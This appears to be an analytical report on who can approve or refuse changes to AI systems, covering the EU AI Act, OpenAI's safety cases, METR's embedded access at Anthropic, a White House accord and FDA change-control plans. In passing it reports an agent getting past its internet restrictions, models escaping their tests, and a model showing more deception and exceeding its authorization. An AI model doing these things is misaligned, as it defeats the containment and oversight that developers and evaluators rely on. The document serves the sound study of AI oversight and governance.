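Under *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act, a new operating system or software architecture can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The recital adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes.

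Suppose the hiring software retrains every month on recruiters' decisions. If the documentation describes the retraining and its limits, each monthly version can stay under the original assessment. If the provider later adds an agent that interviews applicants, it has probably made a substantial modification. Such additions are hard to classify, so *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats agentic capabilities in high-risk uses as a separate case, alongside hiring software and medical devices.

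A new assessment doesn't always require an outside assessor. Under Article 43, which Springlex (2024) reproduces from the Official Journal, providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring. Some biometric systems and regulated products need an assessment by a *notified body*, an organization that a national authority has designated for this work. The provider generally chooses and pays this body. If the hiring software is substantially modified, then, its provider must repeat its own assessment. Public authorities can act against the system later, but they don't have to approve the change first.

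These duties don't apply yet, so nobody knows how strictly authorities will read "pre-determined." The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had moved them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### OpenAI's safety cases

No comparable regulator approves changes to frontier models, so the closest equivalents are procedures that developers have written for themselves. One is the *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement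 learning run. Full safety cases, as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, remain an aspiration.

This puts the review earlier than a release decision. A gate can safely ignore candidates in a sandbox only if the sandbox works; otherwise, the training run itself needs authorization. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models because an agent got through its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

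*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving training runs. The training team argues that its alignment training, containment and monitoring are adequate. Another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the argument triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

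This gate is demanding on paper, and its single-person veto is stricter than a majority vote, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors get enough access to check the claims in the case, but that access doesn't give them the power to refuse it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the principle to later stages, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It names two possible reviewers or overseers, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

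Evidence is mixed on whether insiders can refuse changes in practice. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead quickly to keep release dates. But in September, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deception and more cases of the model exceeding its authorization. So OpenAI does sometimes refuse its own proposals, at least after a serious public incident.

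OpenAI can also revise its procedures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company will update the document as its processes and legal requirements change. Some flexibility is necessary when the technology changes this quickly, but it means the company proposing a change can also loosen the rules, subject to whatever minimum the law sets.

### Embedded evaluators

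A developer can make its internal gate more credible by letting outsiders watch it operate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They are to report incidents, verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

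Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. The six researchers have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They don't need Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material, and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

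METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A statement that "independent evaluators" reviewed a model could therefore mean very different things.

Anthropic chose METR, although under Anthropic's criteria an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Those criteria would still allow some payment. The announced terms don't let METR stop a training run or a release, so its main power is publicity. If METR found that Anthropic was about to install a dangerous update, it could object internally and publicly, but Anthropic would decide whether to install it.

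Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who argues that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell has no data on METR's workload, but code reviewers had a similar problem once agents produced more changes than they could read. METR could sample decisions at random so that Anthropic couldn't predict which ones METR would examine.

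Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On October 9, OpenAI was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It had just dismissed three safety researchers, including one who had co-led its safety case program and another who had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns.

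Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the dismissals. Still, an evaluator that can't compel answers relies on employees to tell it where the problems are. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and OpenAI's evaluators would need similar cooperation.

### The White House accord and Illinois SB 315

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

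Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company therefore selects its own auditor and presumably pays it. No particular kind of change triggers an audit. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Taken literally, this standard is weak because a control can work as the company intended and still be inadequate. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company's gate works even if it checks only whether a new model is profitable. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but nobody outside the company can force it to.

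In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more generally to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic leads the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide what counts as adequate outside review, though it doesn't show that the company's safeguards are poor.

A statute can at least prevent the developer from withdrawing. Illinois SB 315, which Anthropic backed according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Because the audits follow a fixed schedule, a developer could train and release several models between audits. An audit can reveal that a company has been skipping its own authorization gate, but it comes too late to stop most of the changes it examines.

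### Who can refuse

| Arrangement | What triggers review | Who reviews | Can the reviewer block the change? | Can the developer alter the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The initial plan, then any significant change outside it | The FDA, for a fee | Yes | Only with the FDA's authorization |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | The provider, or a notified body it chooses and pays | A notified body can | It lists its own planned changes but can't alter the Act |
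| OpenAI's safety cases | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's own senior leaders | Yes, each of them | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | Nothing specific, since access is continuous | METR, which Anthropic chose | No, but it can publish | Yes, though Anthropic has waived its veto over publication |
| White House accord | Nothing specific | An auditor the company chooses and presumably pays | No | Yes, since the accord isn't enforceable |

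Some proposals from 2026 would go further. Amodei has called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft, according to The Decoder. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports, though it would cover changes made by its own founders.

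OpenAI responded by proposing shared capability limits. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross one, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1. This requirement would trigger review, but the proposal leaves open how it would be enforced. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. If a developer computes the number used to decide whether it needs approval, it controls part of the approval process.

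### Approving a range of changes in advance

The FDA's plans and the EU's exemption both allow changes to be approved before they are developed. The main argument for this is that a learning system would otherwise have to stop learning between reviews. If the stroke software retrains monthly and each review takes three months, every version is three months out of date when it reaches a hospital, and three reviews are always in progress. Meanwhile, hospitals may buy new scanners on which the old version performs badly. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes advance authorization as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

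One careful review of a retraining procedure could also reveal more than twelve hurried reviews of its results, and the reviewer can ask what happens after many updates instead of only after the next one. Claude Code's users rejected far more of its plans than of its individual requests, which is weak evidence for this.

The argument against these plans is that the manufacturer drafts its own permissions. It knows much more than the reviewer about how its software might change, and it benefits from a broad plan. A plan to "retrain to improve accuracy for any group of patients" sounds reasonable but would cover almost any new version. The manufacturer may also choose tests that it expects to pass.

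This objection is strongest where no outsider has to accept the range of planned changes. A provider of hiring software in the EU can list its planned changes, assess the list itself, and later decide that a particular change was on it. That is like letting the coding agent exempt its test tools from review and then decide what counts as a test tool. The objection applies much less to an FDA plan, which works like an authority ceiling because the FDA can reject a vague range before the device goes on sale.

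The FDA would still depend on the manufacturer's word that each version passed. A hospital group could hold the 2,000 test scans and report only a pass or fail. The plan could also expire after two years and require the manufacturer to compare every version with the original as well as the previous one. These conditions would add some work, but far less than a full submission for every update.

Advance approval is harder to justify for frontier training. The stroke company can say roughly what its next version will do, whereas OpenAI cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as one reason its safety cases can't yet match those in aviation. A developer that can't predict what a run will produce can't usefully describe the range of acceptable results. An outside reviewer could still approve narrow classes of change in advance and require a separate decision for anything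 larger. One such class might be repeating an earlier run with corrected data and the same computing power.
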